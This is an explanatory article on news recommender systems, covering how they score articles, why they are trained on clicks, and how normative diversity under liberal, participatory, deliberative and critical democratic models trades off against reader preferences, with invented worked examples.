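# Normative diversity in news recommender systems and its trade-off with reader preference

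## What a news recommender does and what "diverse" can mean

A news recommender is software that selects and orders news articles for readers, often differently for each reader. It may fill part of a newspaper's front page, the "read more" box under an article, a feed in an app or a daily email. Recommenders are useful because news organisations can publish more than a reader has time for. The BBC publishes around 200 items a day, and Vrijenhoek (2026) calculates in *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* that spending one minute on each would take more than three hours. Editors used to make one selection by hand for everyone, but a recommender can make one for each reader, usually by predicting which articles that reader will click.

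Some researchers argue that clicks are the wrong goal for a news recommender, or at least an incomplete one. They reason that news helps people take part in a democracy, so a recommender should also show readers minority, challenging or marginalised viewpoints that they did not ask for. Readers may not like this, and publishers depend on their readers. How to balance diversity against reader preference depends heavily on what "diverse" means, and computer scientists and media scholars have used the word to mean quite different things.

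Publishers are divided on personalisation. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations, including the BBC, Der Spiegel and the LA Times. Seven of the nine personalised some of what readers see. Another had tried it for six months and then removed it.

### How a recommender scores an article

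The simplest recommenders do not personalise. They find articles similar to the one on the screen and show the same list to everyone who opens that article. Personalised systems come in two classic forms.

Content-based recommendation compares a new article with the articles a reader has already opened. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe how this works in POPROX, a research platform that emails subscribers a personal selection of Associated Press stories. Its model, NRMS, turns each word of a headline into a list of numbers, adjusts those numbers for the surrounding words, and condenses them into one list, or vector, for the whole article. Articles with similar headlines get similar vectors. The model then condenses the vectors of everything a reader has clicked into a single vector for that reader. To score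 a candidate article, it multiplies the article's vector by the reader's, number by number, and adds up the results. A closer match gives a higher score, and the highest-scoring articles go to the top of the list.

Collaborative filtering bases its recommendations on other readers' behaviour and ignores the text. *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (Ziegler, McNee and colleagues, 2005) describes the standard version in two steps. The system compares one user's ratings with everybody else's and keeps the most similar users as a neighbourhood. It then predicts the user's rating for each item that the neighbours have rated and the user has not, based on the neighbours' ratings and how similar the neighbours are to the user. On a news site, clicks stand in for ratings. If two readers have opened the same six stories about housing and one then opens a theatre review,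 the system may recommend the review to the other, even though its text has nothing in common with the housing stories.

Both methods work better for films than for news. Films attract viewers for years. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on recommending newly published articles, reports that news stories get most of their clicks within 48 hours of publication. Collaborative filtering needs clicks before it can recommend anything, and by the time a story has enough, it is old. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020), on the recommender of the Dutch newspaper FD, gives this as the reason news sites lean towards content-based methods.

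Those methods can score an article as soon as it appears, but they need a reader's history, and most visitors to a news site never log in. They arrive from a search engine or a social media link and leave almost at once. Even readers with a history have opened only a few of the available stories, and their interests shift faster than tastes in entertainment, according to *News Session-Based Recommendations using Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Many recent systems combine the two methods, which reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them.

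### Why clicks became the target

Training a recommender means adjusting it until it predicts some measurable quantity well. Readers rarely rate news articles, as Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues note in *EB-NeRD* (2024), but every visit leaves a record of which headlines a reader saw and which they clicked. Their dataset, from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, holds 37 million such records from six weeks.

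Research practice reinforced the choice. In *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems*, van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) counted 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommendation model. Of these, 57% used a single dataset, MIND, which Microsoft compiled from its MSN news site. Microsoft also ran a competition on MIND, and entrants won by ranking articles by how likely a user was to click them. Publishers train on their own data but borrow the algorithms, as Ekstra Bladet did for two recommenders it ran during the 2022 Danish election.

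Engineers know that clicks are a proxy for another goal. One told Kareem and colleagues that the team's biggest difficulty was that it wanted to keep people on the platform but could optimise only for short-term results, such as clicks and plays.

A recommender trained on clicks can narrow what it shows a reader. Suppose a site covers only football and politics, and a reader has opened three football stories and one political story. A simple content-based model averages these into a profile of 0.75 football and 0.25 politics, so every new football story scores 0.75 and every new political story 0.25. If the site has five new football stories and room for five recommendations, the list is all football. If the reader then opens two of them, the profile moves to 0.83 football (five clicks out of six) and 0.17 politics (one out of six). The score for politics falls even though the list gave the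 reader no political stories to accept or turn down.

Real models are less crude, and their effect on the mix of topics is harder to predict. Kruse and colleagues compared models from a 2024 competition by having each choose from the same 250 new articles for 200,000 users. Two models from the winning team predicted clicks almost equally well, with each ranking a clicked article above an unclicked one 88 to 89% of the time. One took 46% of its recommendations from the "news" category, while the other took 13% and filled 31% of its lists with sport. A random selection would have contained 16% news. The comparison does not test the football example, because each model ran only once and a fixed set of articles cannot show a list narrowing over weeks. It does suggest that accuracy at predicting clicks leaves much of the mix to chance.

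### Diversity as dissimilarity

Vrijenhoek traces the complaint about monotonous lists to 2001, when Smyth and McClave argued that a good recommendation balances similarity against diversity. Ziegler and colleagues had noticed that an Amazon customer who bought Hermann Hesse's books might get five more books by Hesse, which were sensible suggestions individually but made a poor list together. In 2005, they measured the similarity within book lists, reordered the lists to lower it, and tested them on more than 2,100 people. Accuracy fell but satisfaction rose, particularly for lists from the variant of collaborative filtering that compares items instead of users.

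The usual measure today is intra-list distance, the average dissimilarity of all pairs in a list. For a list R of n articles:

ILD(R) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over every pair of articles i and j in R

Here d(i, j) is the distance between two articles. A list of n articles contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of five has ten. In news, the distance usually comes from comparing the words of the two texts. This is a measure of descriptive diversity, which is how much the listed articles differ from one another, regardless of what purpose the difference serves.

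Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) proved in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion* that a list can maximize the average distance between its items by taking near-duplicates from two distant groups. For example, if four articles sit on a line from 0 to 1, placing two at each end gives an average distance of 0.67, while spacing them evenly gives only 0.56. If the line ran from one political extreme to the other, the list with the highest average would have two articles from each extreme and none in between. In the paper's experiments on film and shopping data, the selected lists did contain many similar or even identical items.

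Random selection can also easily score high on this kind of measure. In the Ekstra Bladet comparison, it scored 0.76, above seven of the eight click-trained models that Kruse and colleagues list individually. Of the content it selected, 38% was auto-generated.

For news, though, the larger problem is what the formula leaves out. Take these five invented stories:

| Story | Topic | Who speaks in it |
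|---|---|---|
| Budget cuts welfare spending | Economy | Finance minister |
| Flu vaccination starts early | Health | Health ministry official |
| New rail line faces delay | Transport | Transport minister |
| National museum reopens | Culture | Culture minister |
| Navy orders two frigates | Defence | Defence ministry spokesperson |

If the distance is 1 between two stories on different topics and 0 between two on the same topic, all ten pairs score 1 and the list has an intra-list distance of 1, the highest possible. But everyone quoted in it works for the government. Suppose two more stories about the budget replace the ones about the museum and the frigates, one quoting a trade union that opposes the cuts and the other quoting people who would lose their benefits. Three of the ten pairs then share a topic, and the score drops to 0.7.

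Changing the distance function d, while keeping the formula, could fix this problem. If d is defined by who speaks, the first list scores zero. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, accept that this would work in theory, but observe that in practice developers mostly compare words. Even with a better distance function, intra-list distance would still compare only the items within a list. It does not account for what the newsroom published that day or what the reader saw yesterday, and it does not indicate how much space each voice should have.

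### Diversity for a purpose

Normative diversity is diversity judged by how well a selection of news serves a stated democratic or editorial purpose. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call a recommendation diverse in this sense if it informs users and supports them in their role in a democratic society. The second list above is clearly better for a reader trying to make up their mind about the welfare cuts, but the first might do quite well for a publisher that wants everyone to hear about the main government decisions of the day. Because the same list can pass for one purpose and fail for another, someone has to state the purpose before normative diversity can be measured.

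The idea came largely from outside computer science. In 2011 Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for the fear that personalisation would enclose each reader in material that confirms what they already think. Researchers dispute how often that happens, but the engineer whose organisation removed personalisation after six months cited echo chambers as a reason. In *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2017) argued that if software can narrow what people see, it can also broaden it. Their article, which appeared in print in 2018, drew design principles from democratic theory, computer science and law. In 2019 Helberger described four models of democracy that a recommender might serve, and researchers later built metrics that compare the mix in a list with a chosen reference mix.

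In a manifesto that came out of a workshop of computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers, Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) treat diversity as a means to ends such as tolerance and social cohesion. They warn that maximising an arbitrary measure of diversity could fragment and polarise the news supply. Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues (2020) reviewed two decades of research in *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity* and found little to no overlap in how different fields define and measure media diversity.

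"Diverse" can refer to topics or to viewpoints, which can cause confusion. A list with varied topics might cover the budget, the railways and the flu, while one with varied viewpoints includes different positions on an issue, such as the minister's case for the cuts and the union's case against them. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek find that research on diversity-aware recommenders focuses mostly on topics, even though many of the democratic arguments for diversity concern viewpoints. This is partly because articles usually come with a topic label but almost never with a viewpoint label.

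Diversity also depends on where it is measured between newsroom and reader. Supply diversity is the variety in what a publisher puts out, exposure diversity is the variety in what a reader is shown, and consumption diversity is the variety in what the reader opens. Suppose 20 of a site's 200 daily articles quote tenants about rising rents. If none of the 20 appears in a reader's list, that reader has no exposure to tenants' views despite the supply. If three appear and the reader skips them all, exposure has improved but consumption has not. A recommender decides exposure, but it cannot show articles that nobody wrote, and it can only make a reader more or less likely to open an article.

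Exposure can differ between groups of readers even when the supply is identical. Across the 32 best submissions to the Ekstra Bladet competition, the share of sport was 6.3 percentage points lower in women's lists than in men's, although both groups' lists came from the same 250 articles. (Usage of these terms varies. Vrijenhoek applies "exposure diversity" to what audiences eventually consumed, and Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj (2023), in *Platforms and Exposure Diversity*, make it cover being exposed to content, discovering it and engaging with it.)

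### Publishers and social media feeds

Much of the public argument about filter bubbles concerns social media, which differs from a publisher's recommender. Vrijenhoek writes that a platform knows a great deal about its users but does not produce the content it distributes, while a publisher knows little about most of its visitors but controls everything it publishes, including the quality. Platforms mainly aim to entertain, with news as a by-product, whereas most publishers also have a mission to inform.

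Social media feeds and publishers' lists also differ in length. A feed can continue indefinitely, so one unfamiliar viewpoint takes up very little of it. A publisher's list is short, and in a list of five, every article the reader did not ask for replaces one they probably wanted. Experiments on social media feeds therefore may not show what readers of a news site would accept. News aggregators such as Google News fall between social media and publishers. They select mostly journalistic work, but they take it from many publishers and write none of it themselves.

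Publishers also have editors who can overrule the software. "We aren't YouTube, we aren't Instagram, we aren't TikTok," one product owner told Kareem and colleagues, adding that editors could decide at any time what the public most needed to know. Much of this control takes the form of business rules, which are fixed instructions that filter or reorder the model's recommendations. One data scientist recalled a content-based recommender that paired a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue with an article about Holocaust Memorial Day because it rated the two as similar. The editors told the team that the pairing might be inappropriate.

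## Deciding which democratic purpose the diversity serves

Normative diversity needs a stated purpose, and many researchers take that purpose from democratic theory. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, took theories that scholars already used to judge newspapers and broadcasters and asked what each would require of a recommender. Helberger developed liberal, participatory and deliberative models and briefly sketched a critical one. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, described the critical model more fully and proposed metrics for all four.

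### Four models and ten articles

An invented case shows how far apart the models are. A town council plans to turn an empty school into a shelter for 200 asylum seekers. In a survey, 70% of residents oppose the plan, 25% support it, and 5% want the town to house the families in ordinary homes instead. The local newspaper has ten articles about it:

| No. | Article | Who speaks | Position on the plan |
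|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan, its cost and how to object | Reporter | None |
| 2 | The town must do its share | Mayor | For |
| 3 | Opposition demands a referendum | Party leader | Against |
| 4 | Shops fear losing customers | Business association | Against |
| 5 | House prices near three older shelters | Economist | None |
| 6 | Church prepares language lessons | Volunteers | For |
| 7 | Nobody asked us | Public housing tenants next to the school | Against |
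| 8 | Eight months in a shelter | Asylum seeker | None |
| 9 | Two councillors answer the same questions | One supporter, one opponent | Both |
| 10 | Charity wants homes, not a shelter | Refugees who run the charity | Homes instead |

The recommender has room for five articles. It is choosing for a reader who follows football and the property market, and who has so far opened only articles by opponents of the plan. These are the lists that each model might produce:

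| Model | What citizens need | List for this reader |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Freedom to choose, and a warning when something is seriously wrong | 5, 4 and three football stories |
| Participatory | Background, and the main viewpoints in proportion to their support | 1, 3, 4, 7, 2 |
| Deliberative | Conflicting arguments on equal terms | 2, 10, 9, 3, 1 |
| Critical | Voices that public debate leaves out | 8, 10, 7, 6, 1 |

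Under the liberal model, elected representatives do most political work, and citizens mainly choose between them at elections. The rest of the time, the news has to alert people to acute problems, a standard the political scientist John Zaller compared to a burglar alarm. Beyond that, people may read what they like. Helberger accepts that this could mean cat videos and celebrity news, provided readers freely choose them. The reader in the example therefore gets stories about house prices, shops and football. Shortly before a council election, article 1 might replace one of the football stories. The newspaper must not deliberately exclude the mayor's view, but it doesn't have to ensure that people read it.

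The liberal model sounds like an ordinary click-trained recommender, but it sets conditions that many such systems would fail. Readers should be able to understand and change their settings, and perhaps to choose between recommenders or read anonymously. Advertisers and political parties should have no influence over the recommendations. A system also fails if its recommendations don't match what people want, however many clicks they get. If a system meets these conditions, even a narrow list may be useful. Someone who reads only about planning law can become an expert other citizens rely on, and Helberger suggests that some filter bubbles might be better described as "expertise bubbles".

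Citizens have to do much more under the participatory model. They take an active part in politics, so they cannot ignore it, and they need background knowledge and an awareness of all the significant interests in society. Editors use the recommender to draw attention to what people should know. Viewpoints appear roughly in proportion to their support. If article 1 takes one of the five places, opponents of the plan should get 2.8 of the other four, supporters 1 and people who want ordinary homes 0.2, which rounds to three, one and none.

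The 5% thus disappear from this list, though not necessarily from the site. Vrijenhoek and colleagues expect only the lists as a whole to cover the full range of opinion. Articles arguing for ordinary homes would fill 20 of the 400 places across 100 lists like this one. Readers need to see the same topics but not the same articles, so another reader might get the church volunteers instead of the mayor. Helberger allows emotional and even activist writing because the aim is to get people involved.

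In the deliberative model, people form their preferences by comparing reasons, including reasons they would rather not hear. Each position therefore gets equal space regardless of how many people hold it, and calm, balanced writing is preferable to provocative writing. Helberger adds that a diverse list is one that challenges the individual reader. Since the reader in the example has heard only from opponents, the mayor and the refugee charity go to the top. Someone who had read only the mayor's side would get the same five articles in a different order. The site should also explain how it selects articles, so that nobody mistakes the five for a complete overview.

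Supporters of the critical model object that calm debate favours people who are comfortable with it, and that the search for agreement can hide inequality. They think citizens need to hear from people whom public debate leaves out, and to ask why it does so. A list based on this model puts the asylum seeker, the refugee charity and the public housing tenants first, and omits the mayor and the party leader, who have other ways to be heard. Emotional and provocative writing is welcome. Helberger thought such a recommender was unlikely to develop under normal market conditions, but that it could be useful to campaign groups, civil rights organisations and public service media.

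The liberal and critical lists have no article in common, so the choice of model can change every article a reader is recommended. Vrijenhoek and colleagues regard none of the four models as inherently better and leave the decision to each publisher. A publisher can also give the recommender only part of the job. Helberger suggests, for instance, that the front page could present a diverse selection while the recommender offers further reading on each story. But some models conflict when combined. Articles that send angry residents to a council meeting might count as a success under the participatory model but raise concerns under the deliberative one.

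### The argument for minority and marginalised voices

The participatory, deliberative and critical models all give reasons to show readers voices that they did not ask for. Put together, the reasons form an argument with four premises:

1. Attention is scarce, and recommenders decide where much of it goes.
2. Recommenders trained on clicks follow majority taste.
3. Citizens, or the groups left out, are worse off as a result.
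4. Publishers have a duty, or at least a licence, to correct this.

Attention and space in a short list are both scarce. Vrijenhoek adds that when editors make an issue more visible, people come to see it as more important. It is less clear how much attention a publisher's recommender controls. Vrijenhoek cites a figure that the average UK adult uses seven news outlets, and many sites leave the top of the front page to editors. If one site's "recommended for you" box omits the asylum seeker's story, readers may still find it elsewhere. The premise is more convincing for a local plan that only one newspaper covers.

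The second premise is true of a simple list of the most-clicked articles, but personalisation complicates it. Suppose a site has 1,000 readers, of whom 50 are refugees. The referendum story attracts 8% of the other 950 readers and 2% of the refugees, or 77 clicks in all. The refugee charity's article attracts 2% of the 950 and 30% of the refugees, or 34 clicks. A most-clicked list puts the referendum story first for everyone. A personalised recommender trained on these clicks puts the charity's article first for the refugees and the referendum story first for most other readers, who hardly ever see the charity's article. That is fine under the liberal model but useless under the critical one, because the critical model depends on the majority hearing from the charity.

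Real systems are also more erratic than the premise suggests. When Vrijenhoek trained standard models on MIND, the mix of topics varied widely, as it did with the Ekstra Bladet models. One model favoured sport and another favoured food and recipes, and neither looks like a reliable guide to majority taste. The filter bubble theory can't support the premise either. Møller Hartley and Petrucci (2024) report in *Diversifying for Democracy* that researchers now see the theory as too simplistic. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that training on clicks doesn't reward a recommender for showing an article that few people will open, however important it is. Publishers have to check whether their own sites bury minority voices.

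The third premise involves two separate claims, one about harm to readers and one about harm to the people left out. Bernstein and colleagues cite psychological research in which exposure to varied viewpoints and backgrounds improved critical thinking and problem solving. A narrow list therefore plausibly does readers some harm, but reading a news list is a much weaker form of contact than working with other people. Someone who accepts the liberal model would deny that readers lose anything when they get what they freely chose.

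Recommenders can also harm the people left out by reinforcing stereotypes about them through repeated feedback. Greater visibility does not necessarily fix this. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that an article can mention members of a minority only from someone else's perspective, or in a negative light. All ten articles in the example are about housing asylum seekers, but asylum seekers or refugees speak in only two. Helberger also points out that a marginalised group may sometimes benefit from a bubble of its own, where members can join forces and find the courage to speak out.

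The duty in the fourth premise is clearest for public service media. Staff at a Dutch public broadcaster and a Dutch public news service told Vrijenhoek that they are "for and from everyone". A commercial publisher usually has no such mandate, but it is still free to recommend stories that few readers would request. Editors have always given space to such stories, and Bernstein and colleagues describe recommenders as extensions of this editorial task.

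The comparison with editors is limited because everyone can see and criticise a front page, while only one reader sees a personalised list, which may draw on private information about that reader. This is partly why Helberger worries about the line between education and manipulation, and why critics object to paternalism. Vrijenhoek and colleagues would require any recommender that promotes one type of voice to disclose its criteria and methods and to allow audits.

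The argument is strong for a public broadcaster or a dominant local newspaper that has examined its own recommendation lists and found certain voices missing, but much weaker as a general claim about every recommender that learns from clicks.

### Three meanings of "minority"

So far "minority" has covered several things that are easy to confuse: an opinion that few people hold, a social group with little power, and a speaker whom journalists rarely quote. Vrijenhoek and colleagues separate what is said from who says it, using the Representation metric for opinions and Alternative Voices for people from minority or marginalised groups.

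Even the term "minority group" has no internationally agreed definition. The United Nations Minorities Declaration of 1992 refers to national, ethnic, religious and linguistic groups, and in practice many people add gender identity, disability and sexual orientation. The tenants in article 7 would not count under the UN wording, although they may have very little influence over what the council builds next to them.

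People who work on recommenders often leave diversity undefined. Vrijenhoek and three co-authors interviewed 12 staff at a public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library in the Netherlands, and asked each to choose a diverse set of five items from 15. Several treated LGBTQ-themed items as inherently diverse. One counted a political outsider as diverse, and another thought of people outside the Randstad, the country's dominant urban area. A broadcaster employee said diversity meant "multiple colors, multiple opinions, multiple cultures". Eleven of the 12 were white and nine were men, which the researchers say is typical of people who build recommenders in the Netherlands. They caution that such a group may be less aware of what other groups need.

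The three meanings come apart when applied to particular speakers on the shelter plan:

| Speaker | Few people share the opinion | Group has little power | Journalists rarely quote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees who want ordinary homes instead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public housing tenants who oppose the plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ethnic-minority shop owner who opposes the plan | No | Yes | Perhaps |
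| Rich fringe party that wants to deport every refugee | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer who inspected the school | No | No | Yes |

The fringe party is a problem for any recommender that promotes rare opinions. If it wins 2% of the vote but has a wealthy donor and appears in the news every week, a rule that favours unusual opinions would give it still more space. Vrijenhoek and colleagues partly guard against this, because their critical model also considers whether the person holding the opinion belongs to a minority group. But they acknowledge that opinions are hard to identify with software, and they suggest using politicians' party positions as a temporary substitute. The fringe party would then count as a rare viewpoint, while the refugees and tenants, who have no party of their own, might not count at all.

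The opposite difficulty arises with the shop owner, a minority speaker who agrees with 70% of the town. The shop owner should count towards a goal about who speaks, even if some might feel that such a speaker adds nothing to the list. If a recommender included members of minorities only when they dissented, readers would get the impression that each group thinks alike. But ten speakers like the shop owner would leave the range of opinion as narrow as before, so a publisher that wants diversity in both speakers and opinions has to check them separately.

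The engineer belongs to no disadvantaged group and holds no unusual view, but may know better than anyone whether the school is fit to live in. Including the engineer is worthwhile because it makes the coverage better informed, but it does not help people whom society excludes.

### False balance and harmful claims

Giving a poorly supported position as much space as a well-supported one can make a dispute look more even than it is. For the shelter plan, the deliberative list gives ordinary homes, which 5% of residents support, as much space as each of the other two positions, so a reader might conclude that the town is evenly split three ways.

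Equal space is probably acceptable for opinions about what the town should do. The deliberative list is meant to compare arguments, and a good argument may start out with few supporters. The newspaper can print the survey results alongside the list. Equal space is much harder to defend for factual claims. Suppose opponents say that crime doubled around an older shelter, but police records show that it did not change. Presenting the claim and the records as two viewpoints would mislead readers. A publisher can avoid this by balancing only opinions about what to do and having editors check the facts before an article reaches the recommender. A proportional list would also reduce the problem, but it would make small groups harder to hear.

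Some fringe content is objectionable for reasons other than inaccuracy. Sax (2022), in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, approaches such content through agonism, a theory associated with the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe. Mouffe holds that political conflict is permanent and that democracy should make it productive. In her view, people may fiercely attack each other's ideas and power, but the conflict stops being democratic once they see each other as enemies to exclude or destroy rather than adversaries with a right to take part.

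Sax applies this distinction to the Covid-19 pandemic, arguing that a recommender should make room for passionate and anti-establishment voices, but not for conspiracy theories that portray those in power as criminals who want to harm the population. The amount of provocation also matters, because many provocative articles about immigration could turn opponents into enemies even if each were acceptable on its own. Sax therefore suggests estimating how much provocation each reader can take, but concedes that nobody can yet do this reliably.

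The distinction helps, but it cannot replace fact-checking, because a polite article can be false and an article accusing officials of crimes can be true. Sax also admits that someone has to decide where the distinction lies, and that this gives them the kind of power agonists distrust. At a news publisher, that person will usually be an editor, to whom readers can at least complain.

### A concept without an agreed meaning

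Vrijenhoek and co-authors suggest that diversity may be an "essentially contested concept", one that people are likely to dispute indefinitely. If so, a diversity score might seem to measure little more than its designer's preferences.

They reply that waiting for agreement would stop the work. Without a definition, developers tend to measure whatever their data make easy, so refusing to define diversity is not neutral either. They propose that each organisation define diversity for its own case and state the definition clearly. The interviews show why this is necessary. One person at the broadcaster explained that colleagues confuse recommending different things to different people with showing several perspectives on one topic. A recommender could do the first perfectly by showing supporters of the shelter only other supporters, and opponents only other opponents.

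This is a good answer to the claim that the concept is unusable, but it leaves publishers a lot of freedom. Vrijenhoek and colleagues would let a publisher adopt the deliberative model and then, for practical reasons, replace equal representation of opinions with a balance of background and opinion pieces. That may be a sensible compromise, but it also means a publisher could call its recommender deliberative even if every opinion piece it recommended opposed the shelter. Publishers would find it harder to choose a definition for convenience if they published it and fixed it before anyone saw the scores.

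### Partisan newspapers and watchdogs

A socialist weekly or a conservative tabloid may reasonably ask why it should promote its opponents. Many of its readers chose it for its politics, and press freedom includes the freedom to take sides. The liberal model supports this position because it calls for variety across the whole media system. Helberger also imagines different recommenders for different needs. A one-sided recommender does little harm if its readers know its political leaning and also use other sources. This defence is weaker for a town's only newspaper, and a public broadcaster with a mandate to serve everyone cannot use it.

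A newspaper can take sides and still offer diverse views. A left-wing newspaper that supports housing asylum seekers could show the disagreement between the mayor, who wants a shelter, and the refugee charity, which wants homes. Bernstein and colleagues similarly say that the right type of diversity depends on a publisher's editorial mission and business model.

Watchdog journalism fits less well into any scheme for balancing viewpoints. Suppose reporters discover that the mayor's brother owns the school and would profit from the lease. The story is neither for nor against housing asylum seekers there, so a recommender can balance positions without including it. Pairing the story with the mayor's denial, as though they were two equal opinions, may even weaken the finding. Under the liberal model, however, everyone should hear this kind of alarm. The simplest solution may be a separate rule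 that guarantees important investigations a place in the recommendations. A publisher can also work out its own goals, as Ekstra Bladet did in a series of workshops.

### What the research leaves out of journalism

The missing watchdog is one of several complaints Møller Hartley and Petrucci make about research on diverse recommenders. They analysed 57 social science and computer science articles published between 2011 and August 2024. For each article, they looked at the problem diversity was supposed to solve, the cause of that problem, the moral judgements in the article and who was expected to provide the solution.

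They found that until 2018, computer scientists mostly presented diversity as a way to keep readers from tiring of similar articles. Later work presented it as a way to counter filter bubbles and protect democracy. Researchers' reasons for measuring diversity changed more than what they measured. Most still counted topics or placed political views on a left-right scale. This gap between reasons and measurements, which van Drunen and Vrijenhoek also noticed, helps to reconcile the paper with Sax, who finds that liberal and deliberative theory dominate the field.

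According to Møller Hartley and Petrucci, this narrow focus neglects much of what people value in news. Lifestyle and service journalism can help readers with private problems that also have a public side, and lighter stories give communities something to talk about. Few systems try to connect active citizens or let them influence the agenda. In the shelter case, a profile of the school's retired caretaker might do more to bring neighbours together than another statement from a party leader, though a left-right scale would give the profile no value.

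Some of this criticism applies more to the measurements than to the theory behind them. Helberger's participatory model already includes non-political stories that help people reflect on everyday life. The study's search required the word "diversity", so it could miss work that refers only to "pluralism", and it quotes examples of the different framings but doesn't count how often each occurs. It therefore shows that these blind spots exist, but not how common they are.

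Møller Hartley and Petrucci also object that researchers usually examine one site at a time. A person may read about politics on one site and visit another only for sport, and adding political stories to the sports site might drive that person away. This narrow focus is a serious problem for anyone judging a reader's whole news diet. It matters less to a publisher checking whether its own selection is fair, since the publisher is responsible for that selection whatever its readers do elsewhere.

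Their last concern is that if better software is the solution to a lack of diversity, computer scientists gain influence over a question that journalists and editors used to settle. The guidelines in *Recommenders with a mission* partly address this, because they begin with a discussion in which the editorial team helps choose a democratic model, before the publisher selects its metrics. Vrijenhoek notes that in practice, technical teams usually design the recommender on their own, and editors join once development is well under way.

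## Deciding how far to depart from what readers choose

A publisher that has chosen a purpose still has to decide what to do when readers prefer other articles. Suppose the newspaper in the shelter example wants readers to see the main arguments about the plan, but most of them are following a murder trial. It could recommend articles about the trial, the shelter or both. To judge how far each list departs from what readers want, the newspaper first has to decide what counts as wanting an article.

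### Clicks, wishes and second thoughts

Revealed preference is what readers click, stated preference is what they say they want, and reflective preference is what they would endorse on reflection. All three can differ in one person. In a month, a nurse might open 20 reports about the trial and two about the council, despite having settings that ask for health and local politics and exclude crime. If the council then approves the shelter, the nurse, whose mother lives next to the school, might wish the newspaper had recommended the article on house prices near older shelters. Neither the clicks nor the settings would have led a recommender to that article.

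A publisher can record clicks and settings, but not what a reader would want after thinking it over. Researchers therefore often treat stated preference as a stand-in for reflective preference (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*). This is reasonable for answers given in a careful interview, but less so for boxes ticked while signing up. Reflective preference doesn't necessarily favour diversity either, since the nurse might decide on reflection to read less news and sleep more. A publisher may therefore be wrong to claim that a particular reader would later be grateful for more diverse news, though the town may still need informed voters whatever that reader wants.

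Stated and revealed preferences overlap only partly. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the two for 698 users of a mobile news app over six months. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among the interests in their profile. However, 62% still matched when Park shuffled the profiles between users, because many people list and read the same popular categories. Park also compared each user's full set of interests with the three categories they clicked most, dividing the number of shared categories by the number in either set. The average score was 0.23. For comparison, someone who listed five interests and had two of them in their top three would score 0.33.

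### Why a click is weak evidence

Readers' clicks depend partly on where a story appears. For *Is this a click towards diversity?*, Loecherbach, Welbers and colleagues (2021) had 247 people in the Netherlands make almost 23,000 choices on a test site that showed nine real news stories at a time in a three-by-three grid. Readers selected the story in the top left corner 31% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner 8% of the time. On phones, they selected the top story over 50% of the time. The effect of position was much the same across topics, except that it was weaker for sports stories and for topics that a reader had rated as of no interest. A recommender that learns from clicks is therefore learning partly from its own earlier rankings.

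A click also shows only that someone opened an article, and they may have regretted it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes the empty bowl as a request for more will refill it, even if the guest wanted it taken away. Refilling a bowl of salad might have been fine.

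Their model divides a person into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a deliberate self, which thinks ahead. The person goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability p, the person automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. Items are worth v on average to the deliberate self until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. The person also gives up W for each item, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time.

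A visit therefore has two phases. While the deliberate self wants more, the person goes through 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may keep going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

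If the expected benefit is negative, the deliberate self stays away altogether. Here is what happens when v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75, and the platform makes its content harder to put down:

| p | Items wanted | Items consumed on impulse | Length of visit | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 | No visit (would be 13) | None (would be −5) |

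If a platform measured only the length of visits, its results would seem to keep improving until the person suddenly quit. The platform also couldn't tell this apart from a real improvement. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.75 to 0.8, visits also grow from four items to five, but the benefit rises to 5 instead of falling to 3.

Appealing to impulse isn't always bad, since a gripping investigation can be both hard to put down and worth reading. If raising p to 0.5 also raised v to 2.5, the benefit would rise from the original 4 to 5.

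The model explains how even a publisher that cares only about its readers could misread their behaviour. But it assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's real ones, a philosophical position that the mathematics doesn't prove. It also concerns how long people stay on a feed, while many visits to a news site last for one article. And the deliberate self may have no interest in diversity; it might just prefer football analysis to transfer rumours. The model is a good reason to distrust clicks, but a publisher needs other evidence to decide what to show instead.

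### What readers say and what they do

Few people say they want news that challenges their views. The Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?* reports that, in its 2026 survey of 48 markets, 45% of respondents preferred sources without a particular point of view, 22% preferred sources that shared their own, and 15% preferred sources that challenged it. These preferences had changed little in the 40 markets also surveyed in 2020. The largest shifts were a fall of four percentage points for sources that share the respondent's view and a rise of five for "don't know".

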